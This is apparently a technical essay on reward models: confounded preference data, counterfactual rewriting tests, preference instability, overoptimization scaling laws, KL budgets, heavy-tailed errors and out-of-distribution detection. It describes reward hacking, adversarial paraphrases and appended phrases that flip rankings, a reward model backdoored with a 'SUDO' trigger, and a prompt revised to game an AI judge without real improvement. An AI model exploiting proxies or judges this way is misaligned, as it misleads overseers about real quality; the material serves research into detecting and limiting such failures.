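Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe conditions the data must meet for a reward model to learn causes rather than correlations. They treat a prompt with two responses like the treatment in a medical trial, and the annotator's choice as the outcome. No hidden factor may influence both what annotators see and what they choose, and every combination of the features that matter must have some chance of appearing.

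Ordinary data collection makes both conditions hard to meet. People often judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Medical experts, for example, ask specialized questions and like the jargon-filled answers they receive, so a model could learn that jargon is good for everyone. Some features also nearly always occur together, such as completeness and length.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect of correlated features using a public dataset in which responses have separate scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They set the true reward to a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, with no interaction between the two. They trained reward models on 15,000 pairs, varying the correlation between the features. The shifted test used only pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.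 The second column below comes from their formula, 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, which assumes normally distributed features.

| Correlation in training (ρ) | Training pairs in which the features disagree | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on shifted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Raising the correlation lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on the ordinary test and by 6.7 points on the shifted one. Only pairs in which the features disagree show which feature matters more, and correlated data contains few such pairs. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the third row is close to what a developer would get by using the dataset unmodified. The models were small networks on top of a frozen language model, which may explain why none of the accuracies is high.

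A second experiment used two groups of simulated annotators, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness. In the original data, each group saw only its own type of prompt. Models trained on that data were 53% to 55% accurate at predicting a group's choices on the other type. A design meant to stop the model from confusing the prompt type with the annotator's aim raised accuracy from 55.9% to 58.9% when a tenth of the training examples paired a group with the other type of prompt. It didn't help when there were no such examples. Here too, the models were told each annotator's aim, which real datasets rarely include.

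As a remedy, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar favour collecting different data, by asking people for their reasons and showing them pairs that differ in one chosen feature. This would make the unstated condition "other things being equal" part of the experiment.

### Changing one feature at a time

Developers can apply the same idea to a finished reward model, for example to measure how much it rewards a cheerful tone. If they compare its average scores on cheerful and gloomy responses, and the gloomy ones contain more typos, the difference reflects both tone and typos. Asking a language model to rewrite each response with only the tone changed is better, but the rewriter tends to correct the typos too.

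*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by rewriting twice. Let A be the effect of the feature on the score and e the effect of the tidying that comes with any rewrite. If a rewrite removes the feature from a response, the original's score minus the rewrite's is A − e. A second rewrite then restores the feature. Its score minus the first rewrite's is A, because both rewrites have been tidied and e cancels.

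To check this, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, a feature that should not matter to a reward model. One review full of typos scored −7.6. Rewritten to begin with a consonant, it scored −5.6, so a single rewrite makes an opening vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points. Rewritten again to begin with a vowel, it still scored −5.6, and the apparent effect disappeared. Across the dataset, the bias of the simpler methods grew as more typos were added, while the bias of the double rewrite stayed near zero.

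The method gave much smaller effects for length in leading public reward models than the simple comparison of averages did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of how people have measured it. One model designed to correct another's length bias had improved less than it first appeared to, and may have started to penalize complexity instead.

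The proof that the method works assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score is additive with the feature's effect. The second assumption is again that features do not interact. If it fails, the double rewrite still compares texts with the same unwanted changes, but it measures the feature's effect among rewritten texts, which may differ from its effect among the originals.

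RATE also reports an average, and in the confidence example an average was the problem. The method would be more informative if a developer ran it separately on right and wrong claims. People would want confidence to raise the scores of right claims and lower those of wrong ones. A reward model that had learned a flat +0.8 would raise both, so the developer would see the missing condition before any optimization. The developer would have to guess which background condition to split on, and would need human judgments for comparison, because RATE measures only what a reward model responds to. Reber and colleagues add that it is unclear how a measured sensitivity will affect a policy trained against the model.

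Some researchers train reward models on pairs of answers that differ in one feature. In Crome, a 2025 method, a language model lists the attributes that should determine quality and rewrites answers to strengthen or weaken one at a time. The reward model learns from these pairs, and from others that differ mainly in irrelevant features and are labelled "tie". Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mention a related method that treats every prompt-independent feature, such as length, as irrelevant and adds data to cancel its influence. Their own example suggests that treating length as irrelevant is risky, so someone still has to decide which features should be held equal. The best length depends on the task, since a summary should be more concise than a story, and a model that had learned to ignore length would misjudge both.

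### Changes that should make no difference

The reverse test changes something that should not matter and checks whether the ranking stays the same. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applied it to four reward models, using only pairs that a model had initially ranked correctly. A reward model counts as unstable on a pair if some change reverses its preference without changing people's preference.

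In the paraphrase test, the researchers found the words that most affected the score, had GPT-4o reword them, and repeated this up to 15 times or until the ranking flipped. In another test, they appended a warning ("This response may be harmful or misleading") to the better response and praise to the worse one, trying up to five pairs of phrases. On a harmlessness dataset, paraphrasing reversed between 31% and 53% of the correct rankings, depending on the model, and the added phrases reversed between 27% and 76%. One of the four models had been deliberately corrupted during training so that the word "SUDO" in the prompt would invert its judgments, and there the reversal rate was 92.5%.

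These results come from a search for failures, so they do not measure how often an innocent rewording flips a ranking. Other things may also not have been equal. The search stops when the model's ranking flips, and it relies on GPT-4o's instructions to keep the meaning the same. In one published example, a sympathetic reply to someone who drinks to cope with stress acquired the opening "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to", which some people might reasonably like less. A reader who does not know the facts also has some reason to heed a warning that an answer is misleading. The experiment therefore mixes real instability with changes that a good judge might take into account, and only human ratings of the altered pairs could show how much there is of each.

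The same study looked for traces of the reversals inside the reward models with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a long list of features (16,384 here), only a few of which are active at once. On the harmlessness data, a classifier using these features distinguished paraphrased pairs whose rankings had flipped from unaltered pairs with 92% to 95% accuracy. A classifier using the raw activity was 51% to 56% accurate, barely above chance. A correction learned from the features restored 81% to 100% of the rankings reversed by added phrases, but only 21% to 65% of those reversed by paraphrasing.

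These results carry over to some extent to disturbances that the researchers had not prepared for, provided they are of a known type. For one of the models, the classifier's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5% when Claude replaced GPT-4o as the paraphraser. With unfamiliar warnings and praise, it fell from 93.9% to 83.1%. In the philosophers' terms, the method enforces an exclusive clause whose exceptions someone has listed, but gives much less assurance about exceptions that no one has listed.

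### When the rest cannot stay fixed

All of these tests assume that a text has separable features, which is not always true. Reber and colleagues asked a rewriter to change the sentiment of a neutral question about whether someone wanted to fold clothes to the same size or perfectly square. After two rewrites, the question was whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". The original had no sentiment to change, so the same question with the opposite sentiment did not exist. Reber and colleagues excluded datasets where this kept happening.

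In other cases the feature exists but cannot change alone. One sampled answer listed what a degree in criminal justice is able to do for a student. Rewriting it to be negative turned it into a list of what the degree is unable to do, and its score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The reward model may have been responding to the gloomier tone or to the answer now being false. Restoring the positive tone brought the score back to 0.109 but also made the answer true again, so the two explanations remain confounded. A double rewrite cancels side effects that both rewrites introduce, but the change in truth reverses with the tone and so is not cancelled.

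One film reviewer called a film without a doubt the worst and claimed to have given it a 2 instead of a 1 out of kindness. The rewriter changed "worst" to "best" but left the 2. Keeping everything else the same made the review contradict itself, but changing the mark to match would have altered a second feature, so neither version is *the* positive counterpart of the original.

Adding a feature to an answer can change other things about it, and which things change depends on who does the rewriting. An added explanation may make the answer longer, but a careful editor could add it and cut something else. The extra length is therefore not an effect of the explanation in the way that slower reactions are an effect of alcohol. So the rule that a comparative claim holds fixed only what the change does not influence does not settle whether length should be allowed to vary.

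The right comparison therefore depends on its use. To find out what a reward model responds to, a developer should isolate the feature as far as the language allows. Predicting what training will do requires varying the features in the combinations the policy will actually produce, which may change as the policy learns. If the concept itself has split into separate parts, as happiness might for a being with no continuity of experience, even a perfect rewriter could not determine what to hold fixed.

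## How far a reward model can be optimized before it misleads

A developer who optimizes against a reward model has to decide when to stop. The corrections to Fermi's theory grow with energy, so physicists can state the energy at which the theory breaks down, but a single limit on KL divergence is unlikely to work for every reward model, because KL takes no account of what the changed outputs mean. A limit in nats might still work for a particular reward model, policy and optimization method.

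### A curve that rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as a policy is optimized against a proxy reward model. Overoptimization means optimizing past the point where further increases in proxy reward lower the true reward. Human labels would have cost too much for so many measurements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold reward, which rose at first and later fell.

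Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two formulas fit the gold reward's gain:

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Broadly, a sets how fast the gold reward rises and b sets how fast the gains erode. If a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws. The gain is 1.25 at that point and would return to zero at 25 nats.

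Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it predicted the results of a later experiment up to n = 60,000 (10 nats) well. As proxies got larger, b decreased smoothly. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence. A breakdown scale should depend in this way on the approximate theory (here the reward model) rather than on the policy optimized against it.

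The reinforcement learning formula is harder to extrapolate because its peak, at d = exp(a/b − 1), depends exponentially on a/b. Lowering a/b from 5 to 4 moves that peak from about 2,980 nats to about 400, but moves the best-of-n peak only from 6.25 nats to 4. The reinforcement learning formula also has an infinite slope at zero, so it cannot hold at the very start of training.

The curve seems to apply beyond ordinary reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard, its error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence.

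All these curves are averages over many prompts, and results for a single prompt can differ a lot from the average. Gao and colleagues print the answers that one proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole and scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model makes mistakes too, so we cannot tell from these experiments where further optimization starts to make answers worse in people's judgment.

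### The same KL, spent differently

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to damage it. The divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning, but with the logarithm of n in best-of-n. Some of the policy change that KL measures in reinforcement learning affects neither reward. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare different methods. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the methods looked more alike.

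A KL penalty did not help either, at least with the settings tested. The policy reached the same gold reward at a given divergence with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping the run early.

Theory suggests that the two methods should give similar results. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove that the per-token divergence between the best-of-n distribution and the ideal KL-constrained policy goes to zero as outputs get longer. They assume that each token depends on a limited stretch of earlier text and that the reward is a sum of local contributions. The number of draws must also grow exponentially with length. With a KL limit of 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token answer needs about 22,000 draws, and a 1,000-token answer needs more than 10⁴³.

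The results do not conflict, because the theorem concerns the ideal policy, whereas Gao and colleagues measured what a training algorithm produced. A developer who finds that best-of-n is safe up to 6 nats has no evidence about a training run that reaches 6 nats.

### A budget that grows with the logarithm of the data

More training data should allow more optimization, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a fraction p of the responses suitable. Annotators compare M pairs, and a policy then uses the results to choose a suitable response, while staying within K nats of a reference policy that ignores reward. The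 policy's average gain over the reference policy satisfies

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The proof treats the divergence and the data separately. Let x be the reward of the chosen response minus the mean reward. Under the reference policy, the average of exp(t·x) is at most exp(t²σ²/2) for any positive t, because rewards are normal. A standard inequality states that the new policy's average of t·x cannot exceed the KL divergence plus the logarithm of that earlier average. So

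t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t gives an upper limit on the gain. This limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives gain ≤ σ√(2K). This accounts for the early rise with the square root of KL that Gao and colleagues observed.

The data limit the possible gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so choosing one brings no gain on average. At best, the policy can pick the top response among the compared ones that suit the prompt, and there are at most 2pM of these on average. The highest of N normal draws is about σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and a calculation like the one above then gives a limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) on the gain.

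With an invented value of p = 0.01, the limits are:

| Comparisons (M) | Largest useful budget (nats) | Limit on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.6 | 2.3σ |
| 300,000 | 8.7 | 4.2σ |
| 3,000,000 | 11.0 | 4.7σ |

The divergence budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Doubling M adds a little under 0.7 nats to the budget. Doubling n in best-of-n increases the divergence by the same amount, so n can grow in proportion to M. But ten times as much data raises the limit on the gain only from 4.2σ to 4.7σ.

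If annotators compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, the results rank all of them, and a policy that uses this ranking matches the growth rate of these limits up to a constant factor. This remains true when the labels contain Bradley-Terry noise.

But the theorem explains only why gains level off, not why they fall. The proxy in this construction is the average true reward given the comparisons, so the policy's expected proxy reward equals its expected true reward. Optimizing beyond the budget therefore wastes effort but does no harm. The declines seen in experiments must come from proxies that make worse use of their data.

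To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on M of its comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The results were much the same when they replaced best-of-n with the exponential reweighting that an ideal KL-penalized policy would apply. Noise that changed a third of the labels made the fit only slightly worse.

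A curve in plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%. The tests could not distinguish the two curves for the smallest proxy, but favoured √(log M) for the larger proxies trained on clean labels. More importantly, the curves describe the height of the peak, not the KL divergence where it occurs. The advice to let K grow like log M therefore rests on the theory, which depends on a quantity nobody can measure directly: p, how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another. Taken literally, the theory implies that no gain is possible on the new prompts, because annotators had never compared any responses to those prompts. The experiments also used no human labels and trained no policies.

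### Forecasting the start of the curve

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, attempt something more modest. They forecast only the first part of the curve, but they do so from human ratings and before any optimization takes place. Take a fixed pool of items, such as summaries, each with a proxy score and an average human rating. Optimization gives more weight to the items with high scores. The average human-rated quality is then

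Q(d) = Q(0) + A·√d + B·d + smaller terms

where d is now the KL divergence itself and not its square root. Let Z be an item's proxy score in standard deviations from the mean, and J its human rating minus the mean rating. Then

A = √2 · E[J·Z]

B = E[J·Z²] − (2/3) · E[J·Z] · E[Z³]

A measures how strongly human ratings rise with the proxy score. The first part of B is negative if items with very high or very low scores tend to be worse than average. The rest of B corrects for a skewed distribution of scores.

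Both formulas come from weighting each item by exp(s·Z) for a small s. Average quality rises by E[J·Z]·s + E[J·Z²]·s²/2, and the KL divergence d is s²/2 + E[Z³]·s³/3. To a first approximation s = √(2d), so the gain starts out proportional to √d. Solving for s more exactly and substituting it into the expression for the gain gives B.

Estimating A and B requires at least two ratings per item when the proxy is a human rater. If the same rating served as both the proxy and the measure of quality, its random errors would appear in both and inflate A. Choi and colleagues therefore used one person's ratings as the proxy and the average of the other people's ratings as the measure of quality. For an AI judge, they used its scores as the proxy and the average human rating as the measure of quality. They estimated A and B from 30% of the items and forecast the gain on the other 70%, repeating this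 for 50 random splits.

They checked forecasts mainly up to d = 0.10. At that point the average errors, in each dataset's own units, were:

| Items and proxy | Average real gain | Error using A alone | Error using A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human rater | 0.215 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o | 0.068 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| Translations, human rater | 0.852 | 0.130 | 0.085 |
| Stories, human rater | 0.333 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

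The forecasts were good, and adding B improved them, though hardly at all for stories. More flexible statistical methods did about as well with the same information. B is hard to estimate because it depends on extreme scores, and 25% to 53% of its confidence intervals included zero, depending on the dataset.

The window is very narrow, however. Best-of-2 produces a divergence of 0.193 nats per prompt, almost twice the largest in the table. Using best-of-2 on a random three quarters of occasions, and a single draw otherwise, would still produce 0.10 nats. Choi and colleagues examined 2,101 combinations of proxy and n, and only four were inside the window, all at n = 2 and with most items tied for the top score.

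The two divergences also measure different things. Choi and colleagues calculate theirs over the whole pool, so optimization can raise average quality partly by shifting weight towards prompts that tend to receive good answers. A deployed system can't do this, because it can only choose among answers to the prompt it is given.

An experiment with real training gave weaker results. Choi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on preference pairs built from one reward model's scores and measured quality with another reward model. At the same divergence, the trained policy achieved about half the gain of ideal reweighting. The forecast's average error was 0.017, compared with 0.021 for predicting no gain.

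### A likeness to truncation error

Choi and colleagues do not compare their formula with an effective theory, but it can be read as one. The term A·√d is the leading prediction and B·d is the first correction. Their relative size,

|B|·√d / A

does the work of the expansion parameter in physics, where the first omitted term is the usual estimate of the truncation error. In an analysis of 1,600 summaries rated for coherence, with GPT-4o as the proxy, the published figures imply that A is about 0.71 and B about −0.073. At d = 0.10 the ratio is 3%, so a forecast that used A alone should be off by about 3% of the gain.

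The same reading fits the best-of-n curve of Gao and colleagues, which has this form with A = a and B = −b. In the earlier example, the correction equals the leading term in size at 25 nats, where the whole gain has disappeared. The curve peaks at 6.25 nats, where the correction is half the leading term, so the useful range ends well before the breakdown scale, as it does for the pendulum.

KL has an advantage over the expansion parameter in nuclear physics, whose form physicists had to guess, because the powers of √d follow from the mathematics of reweighting. But it is hard to estimate a breakdown scale from the two coefficients, because they describe the start of the curve and contain almost no information about where it ends. For GPT-4o's coherence scores, the ratio would reach 1 at about 94 nats, yet no reweighting of 1,600 equally likely items can have a divergence above log 1,600,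 or 7.4 nats.

A small example shows how badly they can mislead. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, sets out a system with only five possible outputs and two faulty proxies, so that anyone can calculate the effect of optimization exactly:

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
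| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A is nearly right about the three common outputs but overrates the two rare ones, d and e. Under exponential reweighting against this proxy, the true reward peaks at about 1.2 nats and then falls. The formulas of Choi and colleagues give a leading coefficient of 0.45 and a correction of +0.005. At 0.10 nats the ratio is below half a percent, and the positive correction wrongly suggests that gains never level off. The formulas miss the peak because d and e are too rare at the start to affect the coefficients much. Low-energy measurements of the weak force failed to reveal the W boson's mass for a similar reason.

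Naturalness, the condition that later coefficients are of ordinary size, fails here because nothing rules out a rare output that a reward model scores far too highly.

### Equal budgets, opposite results

Proxy B has its largest error on output a, which is worthless and already makes up half of what the system produces. Wahi's probabilities give the following results for best-of-n:

| Draws (n) | KL, proxy A | True reward, proxy A | KL, proxy B | True reward, proxy B |
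|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 3.35 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0 |

With two draws, the KL divergence is nearly the same under both proxies, but the true reward rises by more than half under proxy A and falls by more than 40% under proxy B. Under proxy B, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many draws the developer takes, because output a can at most double in frequency. Any cap on KL divergence loose enough to allow the best result under proxy A would therefore also allow the complete collapse under proxy B.

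Wahi gives a starker example of how a policy can move farther without exploiting the proxy more. Three outputs are equally likely and equally good, but the proxy overrates one of them by one point. A policy that moves 0.28 nats by shifting probability away from the overrated output reduces the average error, while one that moves only 0.013 nats by shifting probability towards it increases the error.

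The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues observed is only one possible pattern. According to Wahi, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also allows for steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery, and gives conditions for each.

Proxy B would be easy to detect. Its leading coefficient A is about −0.21, so even a modest set of human ratings would probably show that optimization makes outputs worse from the start. Local measurement is good at finding errors on common outputs but poor at finding them on rare ones. KL divergence has roughly the opposite bias, since it increases only a little when a common output becomes more frequent but much more when a rare output becomes frequent. The two would complement each other well if the increase for rare outputs were always large enough.

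### When errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty may not prevent over-optimization if the reward model's errors can be extremely large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the original policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

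Suppose that a reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. The reference policy produces an error above 10,000 once in a trillion responses. Now take a policy that produces such an error once in a thousand responses and otherwise behaves as before. Its KL divergence is about

0.001 · log(0.001 / 10⁻¹²) ≈ 0.02 nats

and its average proxy reward is at least 10 points higher. Moving to errors above a million, with a frequency of one in 100,000, brings at least the same 10 points for 0.0003 nats. The reward grows in proportion to t, but the price per response grows only with the logarithm of t.

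With normally distributed rewards, the inequality from Aouad and colleagues limits the gain at 0.02 nats to 0.2 standard deviations. Their proof assumes that the average of exp(t·x) is finite, but this average is infinite for a heavy-tailed reward. So the square-root law depends on an assumption about extreme scores, which developers see least often.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 16,000 responses from a chat model and 30,000 strings of random tokens, and also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Most of the evidence pointed to light tails, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. Producing the best sequence from the search 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so it isn't worth exploiting. These results are reassuring about the two models, but a sample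 of 16,000 responses is too small to show how they score responses that occur once in a trillion.

A different measure of distance can close this gap. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on large changes in probability, and proves that a fixed Rényi budget limits the reward for a class of distributions that includes some heavy tails. In its simplest version (order 2), Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the average coverage coefficient. The once-in-a-thousand policy has an average coefficient of about a million, so its Rényi divergence is about 14 nats, compared with a KL divergence of 0.02. Rényi divergence doesn't help with proxy B, because doubling the frequency of a common output is a small change by either measure.

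Light-tailed errors alone do not make optimization safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, true reward rises without limit as the KL penalty shrinks. Gao and colleagues derive a similar result for normal distributions, where each extra point of proxy reward adds a fixed fraction of a point of true reward, or half a point if quality and error have equal variance. Yet true reward declined in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors depend on quality.

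A reward model can mislead even if its errors depend only mildly on true quality. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, true quality has a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but adds random errors with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of responses within one standard deviation of average. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet among responses that score above 6, these middling responses outnumber the excellent ones by about a million to one, so selecting for higher scores almost never yields responses more than one standard deviation better than average.

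### What a KL limit guarantees

A KL limit does guarantee that no type of output becomes too frequent, given how often the reference policy produces it. If a type has probability q under the reference policy and α under the new one, then

KL ≥ α·log(α/q) + (1 − α)·log((1 − α)/(1 − q))

Solving for α gives the highest frequency that a budget allows:

| Frequency under the reference policy | At most, with 0.1 nats | With 1 nat | With 6 nats |
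|---|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion | 0.5% | 4% | 24% |
| One in a thousand | 4% | 22% | 91% |
| One in two | 72% | 100% | 100% |

These figures are useful for planning because they hold for any reward model and any method of optimization. If a developer knows that the reference policy gives dangerous medical advice once in a thousand answers, limiting the divergence to 0.1 nats ensures that the optimized policy gives it in at most 4% of answers to the same mix of prompts, which may still be far too often. A limit of 6 nats, well within the range that Gao and colleagues studied, guarantees almost nothing.

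Turning this into a guarantee about reward takes one more assumption. If the reward model's error always lies within an interval of width W, then, as Wahi shows from a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, optimization changes the average error by at most W·√(KL/2). It follows that

gain in true reward ≥ gain in proxy reward − W·√(KL/2)

For W = 1, the deduction is 0.1 at 0.02 nats and 0.31 for best-of-2. At 2 nats it equals the width of the interval, so the guarantee provides no information at larger budgets.

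The five-output example shows how loose the guarantee is. With best-of-2, proxy A's reward rises by 0.17 and the deduction is 0.27, so the guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.10, although the true reward rose by 0.17. For proxy B, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.18, and the actual loss was 0.13. The guarantee therefore certifies an improvement for neither proxy. Pinsker's inequality also limits how much the proxy reward can rise, so certification can succeed only if the errors span a narrower range than the scores do. A single output that the reward model rates at the top of its scale and people would rate at the bottom is enough to prevent certification. To find W, a developer would need to know the model's worst error on any output, which is harder to establish than the average error that a KL limit was supposed to supplement.

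The guarantees also apply only to divergence in the system's behaviour. A developer optimizing a prompt might allow only short edits, for example, but a one-line instruction can change a large share of the outputs. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised the pass rate on an AI judge's test of reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

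For a fixed reward model, reference policy and optimization method, developers can still use KL divergence to control how far they optimize. They can increase it, check the results against the judgments of people or a stronger model, and record the KL at which quality begins to fall.

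## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Developers use out-of-distribution (OOD) detection to try to judge whether they can trust the score of a particular response. KL divergence cannot be used for this because it describes how far a whole policy has moved. An OOD detector gives each input a novelty score, and inputs above a threshold count as unlike the training data.

A reward model's input is a prompt together with a response, and either part can be new. The prompt may be on an unfamiliar subject, or the response to an ordinary prompt may be in a style the annotators never saw, perhaps because the developer has switched to another language model. Optimization creates a subtler kind of novelty. Best-of-n sampling only changes how often users see responses that the reference policy could already write, whereas reinforcement learning can produce text that the reference policy would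 almost never write.

### Energy scores and likelihoods

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) provided an early baseline in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They ran an open reward model on English texts with pairs of summaries, then machine-translated the texts (the prompts), the summaries (the responses) or both into French, Spanish and German. The last column gives the share of translated inputs that their detector passed as familiar when its threshold was set to pass 95% of the English ones.

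| Translated part | Accuracy | Calibration error | Passed as familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% | 95% |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% | 71.5% |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0% | 71.5% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% | 60.2% |

New responses hurt the reward model much more than new prompts did, and the detector missed most of both. It used only the scores of the two responses, a and b:

energy = −log( exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)) )

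Inputs with higher energy are treated as more novel. The energy formula comes from image classification, where a network's output for "cat" rises as a picture looks more like the cats it was trained on. A reward model's output instead rises with quality. Adding 4 to the scores of both responses lowers the energy by 4 but leaves the predicted preference unchanged. Optimization also raises scores, so as a policy gets better at exploiting the reward model, its outputs look more familiar by this measure. LeVine and colleagues tested the measure on translations and randomly altered words, which were not optimized to raise scores.

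Randomly changing a few words in the responses reduced the reward model's accuracy faster than its confidence. Changing many words reduced its confidence too, and made it better calibrated than on normal text. The detector also worked best on heavily altered text, so it was most useful where the reward model's low confidence was already a warning sign.

A likelihood detector asks instead how probable a text is under the training data. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, built one into the reward model. They kept the language model's original output layer alongside the new scoring layer and trained it to predict the next token in the preference data. A response counts as unsupported if it contains even one token that this layer considers impossible at that point. (A neural network never gives a probability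 of exactly zero, so in practice a developer has to choose a small cut-off.)

Dai and colleagues paired responses that a policy produced during reinforcement learning with the original policy's responses to the same prompts. The reward model agreed with a larger gold model's ranking on 75.9% of the pairs when the responses were supported and 58.1% when they were not. The share of unsupported responses grew during training. When the researchers gave unsupported tokens the lowest possible value during training, the gold reward kept rising at KL divergences where a policy with an ordinary KL penalty had already begun to overoptimize. They leave new prompts as an open problem, because some prompts may have no supported responses.

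Likelihood has a more basic weakness. Whether a point is novel depends partly on where novel points tend to lie, and the training data contain no information about that. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with numbers on a line. Suppose familiar points follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and novel points one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses the exact familiar distribution gives −2 and +2 the same novelty score, and picks out the novel point from a random pair of one familiar and one novel point 86% of the time. A detector that wrongly places the familiar points far to the left gives larger numbers higher scores, and succeeds 92% of the time despite its worse model of the training data.

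### Distance in a compressed representation

A developer can also measure how far a response's features, as the reward model computes them, lie from the usual ones. The standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance D, where

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

Here s is the response's list of features, μ is the average list for familiar responses, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. If the features are uncorrelated, D measures the distance from average in standard deviations. A response 200 units from average in a feature with a standard deviation of 100 has a distance of 2, while one 6 units away in a feature with a standard deviation of 1 has a distance of 6.

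One reason to expect distance to predict error is that a feature's weight is hard to estimate from training comparisons in which the feature hardly varied. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) show in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* that, under simplifying assumptions, subtracting a multiple of the distance from the score gives the lowest score that any plausible set of weights would produce. The argument assumes that the features are correct, so it covers badly estimated weights but not features the model never learned.

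Their reward model, InfoRM, squeezes each response into 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. Training rewards correct predictions of people's choices and charges for information:

maximize log P(observed choice) − β · KL( representation ‖ standard normal )

The encoder maps each response to a distribution over representations instead of a single point. If every response had the same standard normal distribution, the KL term would be zero, but the representation would contain no information about the response. Encoding a detail increases the KL term, so it is worthwhile only if the detail helps predict preferences.

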